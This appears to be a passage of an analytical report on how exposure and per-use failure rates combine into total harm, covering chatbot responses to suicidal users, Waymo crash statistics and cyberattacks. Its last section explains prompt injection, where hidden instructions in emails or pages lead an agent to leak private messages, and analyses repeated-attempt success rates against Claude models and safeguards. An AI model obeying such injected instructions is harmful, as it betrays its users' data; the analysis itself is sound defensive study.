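They give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. To calculate these weights, they assume that each of the four estimates could be off in either direction, by a factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. They draw random values from those ranges many times and count how often each category comes up. About 82% of the draws are mitigating, but they then move some of that weight to "unclassifiable" because harm per exposure rises in a minority of draws. The factors of two and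 1.5 are rough judgements, so the decimal places mean little.

The weights also don't show whether the total number of bad responses rose or fell. With the same ranges, the chance that it rose from 2024 to 2025 is about 85%. A reader who saw only the word "mitigating" and the 58.6% would not learn this, although it follows from the method's own inputs. In one respect, the ranges overstate the uncertainty about the rate. Mengesha and colleagues draw harm and exposure independently, but they calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. An error in the number of users would therefore affect both equally and cancel out when harm is divided by exposure.

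### The total within 2025

Annual totals combine the months before GPT-5 with the months after it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect changes within a period, so a spike and reversal can look like a steady change. Their monthly inputs are enough to check whether that happened here.

To rebuild the series, we need one more figure, the number of weekly American users in January 2025. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users then. Taking 18% of them and dividing by a 75% share of traffic gives 72 million. If we draw straight lines between 34 million, 72 million and 243 million and apply the rates above, we get the published totals of 4.0 million conversations and 2.4 million bad responses in 2024, and 12.3 million and 4.1 million in 2025.

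For December 2025 the calculation is:

**243 million users × 0.15% × 4.33 weeks × 8% ≈ 126,000 bad responses**

The monthly average in 2024 was 200,000 (2.4 million ÷ 12). By the end of 2025, the monthly total was 37% lower than that, even though the yearly total had risen by two-thirds.

| Period | Assumed bad share | Relevant conversations per month | Bad responses per month |
|---|---|---|---|
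| 2024 | 60% | 334,000 | 200,000 |
| January–July 2025 | 60% | 771,000 | 463,000 |
| August–September 2025 | 20% | 1.23 million | 245,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 8% | 1.48 million | 118,000 |

Nearly 80% of the year's bad responses came in the first seven months, when use was growing quickly and the default model had not changed. The monthly total peaked at about 645,000 in July and fell by more than 80% by October. It then rose 15% between October and December because use kept growing while the share of responses that were bad stayed at 8%.

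Comparing the last quarter of 2025 with the last quarter of 2024 would show bad responses falling by about 54%. The category would still be "mitigating", because exposure rose and harm per exposure fell. This category therefore includes both a two-thirds increase in the total and a fall of more than half.

The absolute numbers, including December's, are almost certainly too high, because the failure rates come from difficult test conversations. OpenAI describes bad responses in these situations as rare. If the true rate in ordinary use were a twentieth of the test rate throughout, December would have about 6,300 bad responses and the average month of 2024 about 10,000. The fall would still be 37%, because both figures would shrink by the same factor.

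An error that changes over time does not cancel out, and whether the total fell or doubled depends on which of OpenAI's measures one uses. December had 4.7 times as many relevant conversations as the average month in 2024, so the share of bad responses had to fall by 79%, from 60% to 12.7%, to keep the total from rising. Mengesha and colleagues assume it fell by 87%, to 8%, which would mean the total fell. But OpenAI's clinicians, who compared GPT-4o with the October model directly, found a reduction of only 52%. That would lower the share to 29% and put December's total at about 455,000, more than twice the 2024 monthly average.

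The 52% figure may be too low for ordinary use. The clinicians graded difficult cases, where failures are probably the hardest to remove, and a comparison of two models leaves out OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. But OpenAI has not shown a reduction of 79% or more since GPT-4o in real conversations. Its 65% figure for production traffic is measured from the August version of GPT-5.

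Other chatbots accounted for about 37% of the estimated users by December 2025, and OpenAI's improvements did not apply to them. If ChatGPT's bad share was 8%, the American total was below its 2024 average only if the other chatbots' bad share was below about 21%. If their bad share was still 60%, the total was again more than twice that average. Mengesha and colleagues note that Google had published no figure for how many Gemini users have such conversations, and that character-based companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, tend to validate what users say instead of challenging it.

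The total looks better for OpenAI alone. ChatGPT's weekly users in December were about four times their 2024 average, so the break-even share, at which its monthly total would not have changed, is 15%. At 8%, that total would have fallen by about 47%.

The estimate also holds the 0.15% constant over two years, although OpenAI measured it only once. People may have become more willing to confide in chatbots as they got used to them. If the proportion of users with such conversations was 60% higher in December 2025 than in 2024, the fall disappears.

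The rate of bad responses appears to have fallen substantially in late 2025, though the yearly total probably still rose. By December, the monthly total may have dropped below its 2024 level, which is plausible for ChatGPT but doubtful for all chatbots together.

### From a bad response to an injury

Most bad responses don't lead to an injury. OpenAI counts a response as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's guidelines, which could cover anything from omitting a crisis line to helping someone plan a suicide. Mengesha and colleagues count a failure to discourage suicidal thoughts the same as active encouragement. Both sets of figures measure exposure and frequency, but not severity, the other term in the identity at the start of this report.

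Documented injuries are far fewer than the millions of estimated bad responses. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD's monitor, which left one American case of suicide in 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using their software, they estimated that the 2025 entries involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Two entries accounted for almost all of these, and one of the two was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

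The documented cases give only a minimum number of injuries, so they can't be used to calculate how often a bad response contributes to one. The estimate for 2025 implies 40 injuries if one in 100,000 bad responses contributes to an injury, and 400 if one in 10,000 does. Nobody has published the evidence needed to choose between these rates.

The average severity of bad responses may also have changed as their rate fell. In several of the deaths reported in the news, the person had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages, and safeguards have tended to weaken in long conversations. If an update fixes brief exchanges first, the number of bad responses can fall sharply while the conversations most likely to end in a death stay almost as dangerous. OpenAI has worked on this problem, and estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult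 long conversations. This is encouraging, but the remaining failures matter more when a user returns every day.

### What users would have done otherwise

The net risk depends on what suicidal users would have done without a chatbot. Some would have called a crisis line or told a friend, some would have searched the web, and others would have told nobody.

The same chatbot response can leave a person better or worse off, depending on what they would have done without it. A reply that suggests a crisis line probably helps someone who would otherwise have stayed silent. But even a reply that meets every guideline may be a loss for someone who would have told a parent, because the parent could have come over, removed something dangerous or arranged care. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts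 to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. Her story doesn't establish whether she would have told someone else if she hadn't had the chatbot.

About one in eight American adolescents and young adults use chatbots for mental health advice, according to a nationally representative study described in Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). But to estimate net risk, researchers would also have to ask what those people stopped doing when they started using chatbots, or what they would have done without them.

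The estimates of Mengesha and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much good the acceptable responses would have to do to outweigh the added harm. By their estimates, 2.4 million responses were bad and 1.6 million were acceptable in 2024, while 4 million were bad and 8 million were acceptable in 2025. Bad responses therefore rose by 1.6 million and acceptable ones by 6.4 million. The net effect improved if an acceptable response does, on average, more than a quarter as much good as a bad one does harm. The required benefit is smaller if the true failure rate is much lower than in the difficult tests.

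A quarter may be harder to reach than it seems, because the benefit has to be measured against what the user would otherwise have done. The average could be negative if chatbots mostly replace conversations with people who could help. The harms also vary greatly in severity, and one response that contributes to a death may outweigh thousands that give mild comfort.

### OpenAI's updates in 2026

ChatGPT's weekly users have grown from about 850 million at the end of 2025 to 1.2 billion. The share of bad responses would have to fall from 8% to 5.7% to offset that growth and keep OpenAI's worldwide monthly total from rising. If the share had stayed at 8%, the total would be about 40% higher than in December 2025, though still 25% below the 2024 average on the assumptions above.

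OpenAI has continued to add safeguards. In May it began using safety summaries, short notes a model writes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. They address a weakness, since a request can look harmless until one knows what the user wrote the week before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the May updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations.

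These percentages measure the increase in safe responses, while the October 2025 figures measure the decrease in failures. A 50% improvement could mean safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, which removes a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters. OpenAI did not give the starting level. The tests again used conversations designed to be difficult, and the company did not publish a new rate for production traffic or update the 0.15% figure.

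Another safeguard tries to reduce harm when someone is in danger, whatever the model writes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may alert. When automated monitoring detects signs of a serious self-harm risk, ChatGPT first encourages the user to reach out to that person. A small team of trained staff then reviews the situation, and if they agree that it is serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief message without details of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

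The feature could prevent deaths that no improvement in wording would, but it helps only people who have signed up and whose contact has accepted. It also needs more human reviewers as use grows. At 1.2 billion users, 0.15% is 1.8 million people a week. If one in a hundred of them triggered a ten-minute review, OpenAI would need about 75 full-time reviewers, plus spare staff to meet the one-hour target at night and during surges. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

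OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with stronger restrictions on content about suicide and self-harm, according to Fortune (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, independently tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August and repeated the same prompts after the launch, using more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the new version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought warranted, and that some protections had become worse.

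The institute also tested the alerts parents are supposed to receive. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Test accounts may differ from those of real teenagers in ways that affect detection. But if an alert needs weeks of history, it would come too late for a teenager who writes about suicide on the first day.

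The institute's results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 91%, since the prompts, the users and the standard for a good response all differ. They are useful mainly because the testers ran the same prompts before and after a safety launch, so they could find where the launch made no difference or made responses worse. Neither these results nor OpenAI's tests show how many teenagers receive a bad response in a year.

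OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). To estimate the total number of bad responses, outsiders would need three monthly figures: the number of conversations about suicide, an estimate of how many the detection system misses, and the share with a bad response in ordinary use.

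## Waymo's driverless cars

Most of the figures that are missing for chatbots exist for driverless cars. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service without human drivers in several American cities. It has to report its crashes to federal regulators, and it publishes how many miles its cars drive. Police forces and highway agencies have long recorded the crashes and mileage of human drivers, so researchers can estimate net risk by comparing the two.

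The estimate depends on what the robotaxis replace. A mile in a Waymo is much safer than a mile driven by a person, but it still adds to the total number of crashes if nobody would otherwise have driven it.

### More crashes at a lower rate

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 841 fewer injury crashes (82% fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The count includes any crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, whoever was at fault.

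Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, a total that is missing from the headline figures but can be calculated from them. If the 841 avoided crashes are 82.1% of the crashes that human drivers would have had, human drivers would have had about 1,024, which leaves about 183 for Waymo. That fits the reported rates of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

Three months earlier, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles, also an 82% reduction. The same calculation gives about 155 crashes. Waymo's cars were in roughly 28 more injury crashes over the next three months, or about two a week, while the rate stayed near 0.7 per million miles.

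Yearly figures show the same pattern. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 in 2023 and 47 in 2024. Mileage grew 4.4-fold, so crashes per mile would have had to fall by 77% to keep the total constant. They fell by 33%, and with so few crashes, even that fall could be due to chance.

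Waymo advises readers to compare rates instead of counts, because growing mileage can make incidents appear to be increasing when the rate is falling. Rates are the right way to compare drivers, but the number of incidents really is increasing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer." That is true if the aim is to hold down Waymo's own incident total. But if the added miles replace human driving, the city's total can fall even as Waymo's rises.

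### How the two studies count crashes

Human and driverless crash records don't cover the same events. Until June 2025, federal rules required Waymo to report almost any physical contact. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage. Many of these crashes still go unreported, including about a third of those that cause injuries. Comparing the raw records would make Waymo look far worse than it is.

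To account for unreported human crashes, Waymo compares only more serious crashes and raises the human figure. It starts with police-reported injury crashes and adjusts for the estimated 32% that go unreported. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, sets out the method and matches the human data to the vehicle types, road types and locations in which Waymo operates. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas.

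Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the driverless figure. They started with 1,692 federal records from several companies for July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded events that were not on public roads, were not crashes or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. They read the written account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the company name on the side of the car. They counted the 159 incidents for which they answered "yes" or "maybe", of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

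Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The human rate pools all four cities, including a lot of driving in Los Angeles, where Waymo had driven little. Weighting each city by Waymo's mileage instead makes Waymo's rate 67% lower.

The judgements about the written accounts are subjective, but some evidence supports them. The federal records mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases.

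| | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles, through June 2026 (Waymo / human) | Difference | IIHS: police-reportable crashes per million miles, 2021–2024 (Waymo / human) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | −71% | 1.10 / 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | −90% | 1.56 / 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | −65% | 1.16 / 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | −84% | 3.60 / 3.48 | +4% |
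| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 | −87% | – | – |
| All | 0.67 / 3.77 | −82% | 1.28 / 4.06 | −68% |

Austin is the exception in the IIHS study, but the result there means very little. Waymo had two crashes in 0.56 million miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The paper gives Waymo's crash rate as 3% higher, and the institute's summary, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives it as 4% higher. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

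The two studies disagree more seriously about San Francisco. They measure different kinds of crash, but even counting only injury crashes, human drivers have 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.27 in the IIHS data. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because the IIHS data cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark reflects the busy streets where its cars drive. Official estimates of human mileage in the San Francisco area also jumped by 29% in 2024. That increase may be an error, which would make human drivers there look safer than they were.

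Waymo's adjustment for location is reasonable, because a car that drives downtown should be compared with other cars downtown. But the adjustment has a large effect on the estimate of avoided crashes. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 59% of the 841 avoided crashes. If the true human crash rate there were half of Waymo's estimate, the number avoided would drop to about 560, although the overall reduction would still be 75%.

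The percentage reduction is therefore more robust than the count of avoided crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but with much lower rates, at 0.28 per million miles for Waymo's cars and 1.49 for human drivers. The gap between those rates is 1.21, compared with 3.10 in Waymo's figures. Over 271 million miles, the IIHS rates would give about 330 avoided injury crashes instead of 841.

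Some remaining differences bias the comparison against Waymo, and others bias it in Waymo's favor. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that people crash more at night, especially at weekends. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, a benchmark averaged over all hours understates their advantage. But the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a sober professional would be harder to beat. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers would be useful, but says no suitable public data exist.

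Waymo's injury figures are also lower because empty cars have no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag deployed, a measure that doesn't depend on having passengers, also fell by 82%. That is a good response, but it doesn't explain why the cars were driving empty.

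Neither study is fully independent of Waymo, since both use mileage that the company publishes voluntarily and crash reports that it files itself. Its rivals don't publish comparable mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, which had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation in the same IIHS data. The results are good evidence about Waymo but provide little evidence about other driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues want federal rules to require monthly mileage by location, because reading every crash report by hand won't remain practical as fleets grow.

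### Serious injuries and deaths

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, a reduction of 55. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Even a large error in the human benchmark would leave a big difference.

Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion on their own. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, compared with the 1.1 expected at the human rate. But a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

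At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Only a very low count would be significant, since even if Waymo's true rate matched the human one, there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes.

The serious-injury figure gives some indirect reassurance, since it includes deaths. If all three of Waymo's crashes in that category had been fatal, that would still be half the number expected from human drivers. But the count leaves out any crash for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. Waymo also cites its own reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations like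 this are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can't show what new kinds of fatal crash a driverless car might cause.

### Empty miles and the break-even share

The figure of 841 avoided crashes is based on the assumption that people would have driven the same distance as Waymo's cars. But robotaxis, unlike private cars, also travel empty to reach their next passenger or to wait for one.

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) measures how far Waymo's cars drive without passengers, using monthly records the company files with California's utilities regulator. Between August 2023 and December 2025, the cars drove 86 million miles in the state and completed nearly 14 million trips. Only about 54% of those miles had a passenger aboard. The share rose from 36% as the service grew, but it has stayed at 55–57% since mid-2025. More than 40% of ordinary ride-hailing miles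 are also empty.

If 54% of robotaxi miles carry a passenger, moving a passenger one mile takes about 1.85 miles of driving. If this share applies in every city, Waymo's 271 million miles delivered about 147 million passenger miles. If every passenger had driven a private car instead, they would have had about 552 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate. Waymo had 183, so it avoided 369, less than half of the 841 it advertises.

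Some of those passengers would not have driven, though. They might have taken a train, walked or stayed at home. If a trip replaces no driving, the robotaxi's crashes are simply added to the total:

| Share of passenger miles that replace private driving | Human injury crashes avoided | Waymo injury crashes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 552 | 183 | 369 fewer |
| 50% | 276 | 183 | 93 fewer |
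| 33% | 183 | 183 | none |
| 20% | 110 | 183 | 73 more |

The break-even share is the one at which the two columns are equal:

**break-even share = robotaxi miles per passenger mile × (robotaxi crash rate ÷ human crash rate)**

With Waymo's 82% reduction, this is 1.85 × 0.18, or about a third. With the 68% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found, it is 1.85 × 0.32, or about three-fifths. For serious injuries, where Waymo reports a 95% reduction, it is about a tenth. Total crashes could therefore rise while serious injuries fall, which most people would consider an improvement.

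Replacing an Uber trip removes more human driving than replacing a private car trip, because Ubers also drive without passengers. If 40% of an Uber's miles are empty, each passenger mile takes 1.67 miles of human driving. The break-even share then falls to about a fifth using Waymo's rate and just over a third using the institute's.

In New York, robotaxis could lower or raise the total number of crashes, depending on how much other driving they replace. Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* describes a report by a Hunter College research program and the advocacy group Open Plans, which found that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for each passenger mile, compared with 0.49 for New York's ride-hailing cars. Replacing New York's ride-hailing cars with Waymo's would therefore add about 15% to the miles driven for the same trips, but crashes on those trips would still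 fall by 79% at Waymo's rate or 63% at the institute's. If 2,000 robotaxis instead arrived without displacing any taxis, the report estimates that they would add 293,800 miles a day. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, there would be about 70 more injury crashes a year, unless the new trips also replaced private driving.

Nobody has published a good estimate of what Waymo's passengers would have done without it. YipitData, a firm that analyses electronic receipts, found that 268 early Waymo customers had previously taken 72% more Uber trips than riders who never tried Waymo. This suggests that Waymo competes heavily with ride-hailing, and replacing existing trips is more likely to reduce total crashes than adding new ones. But frequent Uber users may be the people most likely to take extra trips, and early customers may not resemble later ones.

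The break-even calculation assumes that the human driving avoided is as dangerous as the average in Waymo's areas, so a passenger who would have driven drunk counts the same as one who would have driven carefully. It treats empty and occupied robotaxi miles as equally risky. It counts trips that replace walking or cycling as avoiding no crashes, although pedestrians and cyclists do get hit. It also ignores any effect of extra traffic on other vehicles and assumes that a trip is the same length by robotaxi as by human-driven car.

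### Will people travel more?

In the long run, cheap driverless travel could change how much people travel as well as how. *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (University of Texas at Arlington, 2026) describes a review by university researchers Naz and Mattingly, which found that automated vehicles increase total driving by about 6% on average, with increases of 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for privately owned ones.

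Riggs (2026) objects in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?* that most of the 25 studies in the review are simulations, often using travel surveys from before ride-hailing became common. Many assume that driverless cars make travel cheaper and less tiring, so they almost automatically predict more driving. Riggs points instead to Waymo's record, which shows that the share of miles its cars drove empty fell from about 63% to 44% after 2023.

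This is a fair criticism of the 6% figure, but Waymo's record doesn't answer the question either. A lower share of empty miles means the fleet serves its passengers more efficiently, but it doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have stayed at home. The share has also stopped falling, although Waymo has a financial reason to reduce it further. In Streetsblog's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), the company argues that it pays for every empty mile, whereas ride-hailing platforms pass that cost on to their drivers.

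If driverless cars replaced all human-driven cars, a 6% increase in miles driven would hardly affect the drop in crashes. An 82% lower crash rate would still mean 81% fewer crashes, and a 68% lower rate would mean 66% fewer. The extra driving is a much stronger reason to worry about congestion than about safety.

Waymo argues that its cars could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. This is the wrong test. If cars with an 82% lower crash rate replaced every human driver, driving could grow more than fivefold before crashes rose. But a small fleet barely changes total driving, whatever it does. If all its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, a city's traffic might grow by a tenth of a percent, and crashes would still go up. The better test for now is how much human driving each robotaxi mile removes. Teoh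 and colleagues also warn that added traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit.

### Taking the cars off freeways

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market that had them, which were five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

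This was the second pause of the year, as Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, made corrections and gradually resumed from late July. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a federal recall report that Waymo filed in June describes more than a dozen intrusions into closed freeway work zones. The corrections were meant to reduce risk per mile, but the intrusions continued. The ban instead reduces exposure by ending driverless miles on California's freeways, which eliminates the risk from those miles regardless of how well the software handles roadworks.

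This is consistent with the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as crashes. A crash rate leaves out cars that drive through work zones without hitting anyone, but at freeway speed the first such crash could kill several workers. California therefore had good reason to act before it had a crash rate to consult. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The state has not set a date for its return.

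The effect on total risk is less certain. Some passengers will now take the freeway with a human driver, and others will ride in a Waymo on slower streets with more intersections and pedestrians. Waymo has not published a crash rate for its freeway driving, so outsiders can't tell whether these alternatives are safer than the rides they replace.

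## Cyberattacks, where attackers choose how often to try

An attacker can try a hundred slightly different attacks on an AI system until one works, whereas the construction zones a Waymo encounters don't adapt to its driving. For chatbots and robotaxis, exposure depends mostly on how many people want to chat or travel. In cyberattacks, the attackers decide how often to try, and they can try more often in response to a safeguard. A low failure rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to total harm unless we also know how many attempts to expect.

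### One attempt and many

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that attempts are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If *p* is 1% and *n* is 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

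| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

If a safeguard makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker who tries ten times as often gets back to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Making that many more attempts is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand and a much smaller one for someone running a program overnight.

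How much this matters depends on the harm each success does. If every success does the same damage, the expected total is *n* × *p* times that damage, as in the identity at the start of this report. If one success is enough to copy a company's whole customer database, later successes add little harm, so the chance of at least one success matters more than the expected number of successes.

Attackers also have costs. If an attempt costs $1 and a success is worth $500, attacking pays as long as more than 0.2% of attempts succeed. Cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.5% leaves attacks profitable, and attackers may try more often. Cutting it to 0.1% could make them give up, which would reduce harm by more than the 90% drop in the success rate. But if automation lowers the cost of an attempt to 10 cents, attacking pays again, because the break-even success rate falls to 0.02%.

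### Prompt injection

AI agents read web pages, emails and documents for their users. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in this material, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the user. An agent asked to summarise an email might then send private messages to a stranger.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports tests of this in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both give results for single and repeated attempts. In one test, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan gets 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which Claude operates a computer through its screen. These are the results with extended reasoning and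 without extra safeguards, roughly in order of release:

| Model | Success rate per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts | Share expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 11 of 14 (79%) | almost 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | almost 100% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 3 of 14 (21%) | 58% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 (50%) | almost 100% |
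| Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 (29%) | 81% |

From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5, the success rate per attempt fell by 95%, while the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually got through fell by 64%. Mythos 5 did slightly worse here than the older Mythos Preview, though a difference of one scenario in 14 means little. It did clearly worse in web browsing, where 30% of attempts succeeded against it, compared with 6% against Mythos Preview.

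Models with the same single-attempt success rate can differ when attackers try repeatedly. In another Gray Swan test, of agents that use software tools, one attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 alike. With 100 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.6%, 6.1% and 4.8% of the time, respectively, so they were twice as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5.

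Safeguards added around a model can also protect much better against single attempts than against persistent attackers. In coding tests of Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning, they cut the success rate per attempt from 45% to 9%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 is an extreme case because Gray Swan had trained the attacker partly against that model. For Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, the safeguards cut the success rate per attempt by 70%, but cut the number of scenarios in which the attacker ever succeeded by only 35%, from 23 to 15.

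The best result comes from browsing, where an updated set of safeguards stopped every attack on Mythos 5 in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. But even with no successes in about 1,300 attempts, the true success rate could still be 0.2%, which would give an attacker who made 200 independent attempts about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also improve. According to Mythos Preview's card, attacks got through in one of 148 browsing environments. Two months later, Anthropic tested the same model with stronger attacks in more complex environments, and the attacks got through in 19 of 129.

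### Why attempts are rarely independent

In the computer-use test, attackers broke into far fewer scenarios than expected if attempts were independent, probably because some scenarios were much easier than others and successes were concentrated in those. If 100 companies' systems each fail against 1% of attacks, 100 attempts on each would breach about 63 companies. If one system always fails and the other 99 never do, the average failure rate is still 1%, but attackers breach only one company. For a given average, differences between targets always lower the expected number of breached companies.

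Learning has the opposite effect. Attackers who see why an attempt failed can improve the next one. If the success rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 45%, compared with 10% if the rate stays fixed. Attackers can also share what worked, so one success makes many others likely. Defenders learn too, and a developer who notices a successful attack may be able to prevent another.

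### Blocking accounts

Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A developer who detects an attack can block the account, which limits *n*. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed and that each failed attempt has a 5% chance, *d*, of getting the account blocked. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the block is:

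***p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*) = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%**

Without blocking, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. Blocking lowers the chance of success to 60% for an attacker who opens five accounts and 84% for one who opens ten. It therefore works much better if new accounts are expensive or hard to get.

It does little against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the developer. The attacker only has to put text where agents will read it, and each agent that reads it is another attempt, so *n* grows with ordinary use. If 0.1% of reads succeed, a page that a million agents read would compromise about 1,000 of them. If agents become ten times as common, the success rate must fall by 90% to keep the number of compromised agents from rising. Developers can still limit exposure by detecting the page and stopping their agents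 from reading it.

### From one product to the world's software

Attackers and defenders also use AI to look for flaws in ordinary software. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each known flaw an identifier. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit is stable at about 1.4%.

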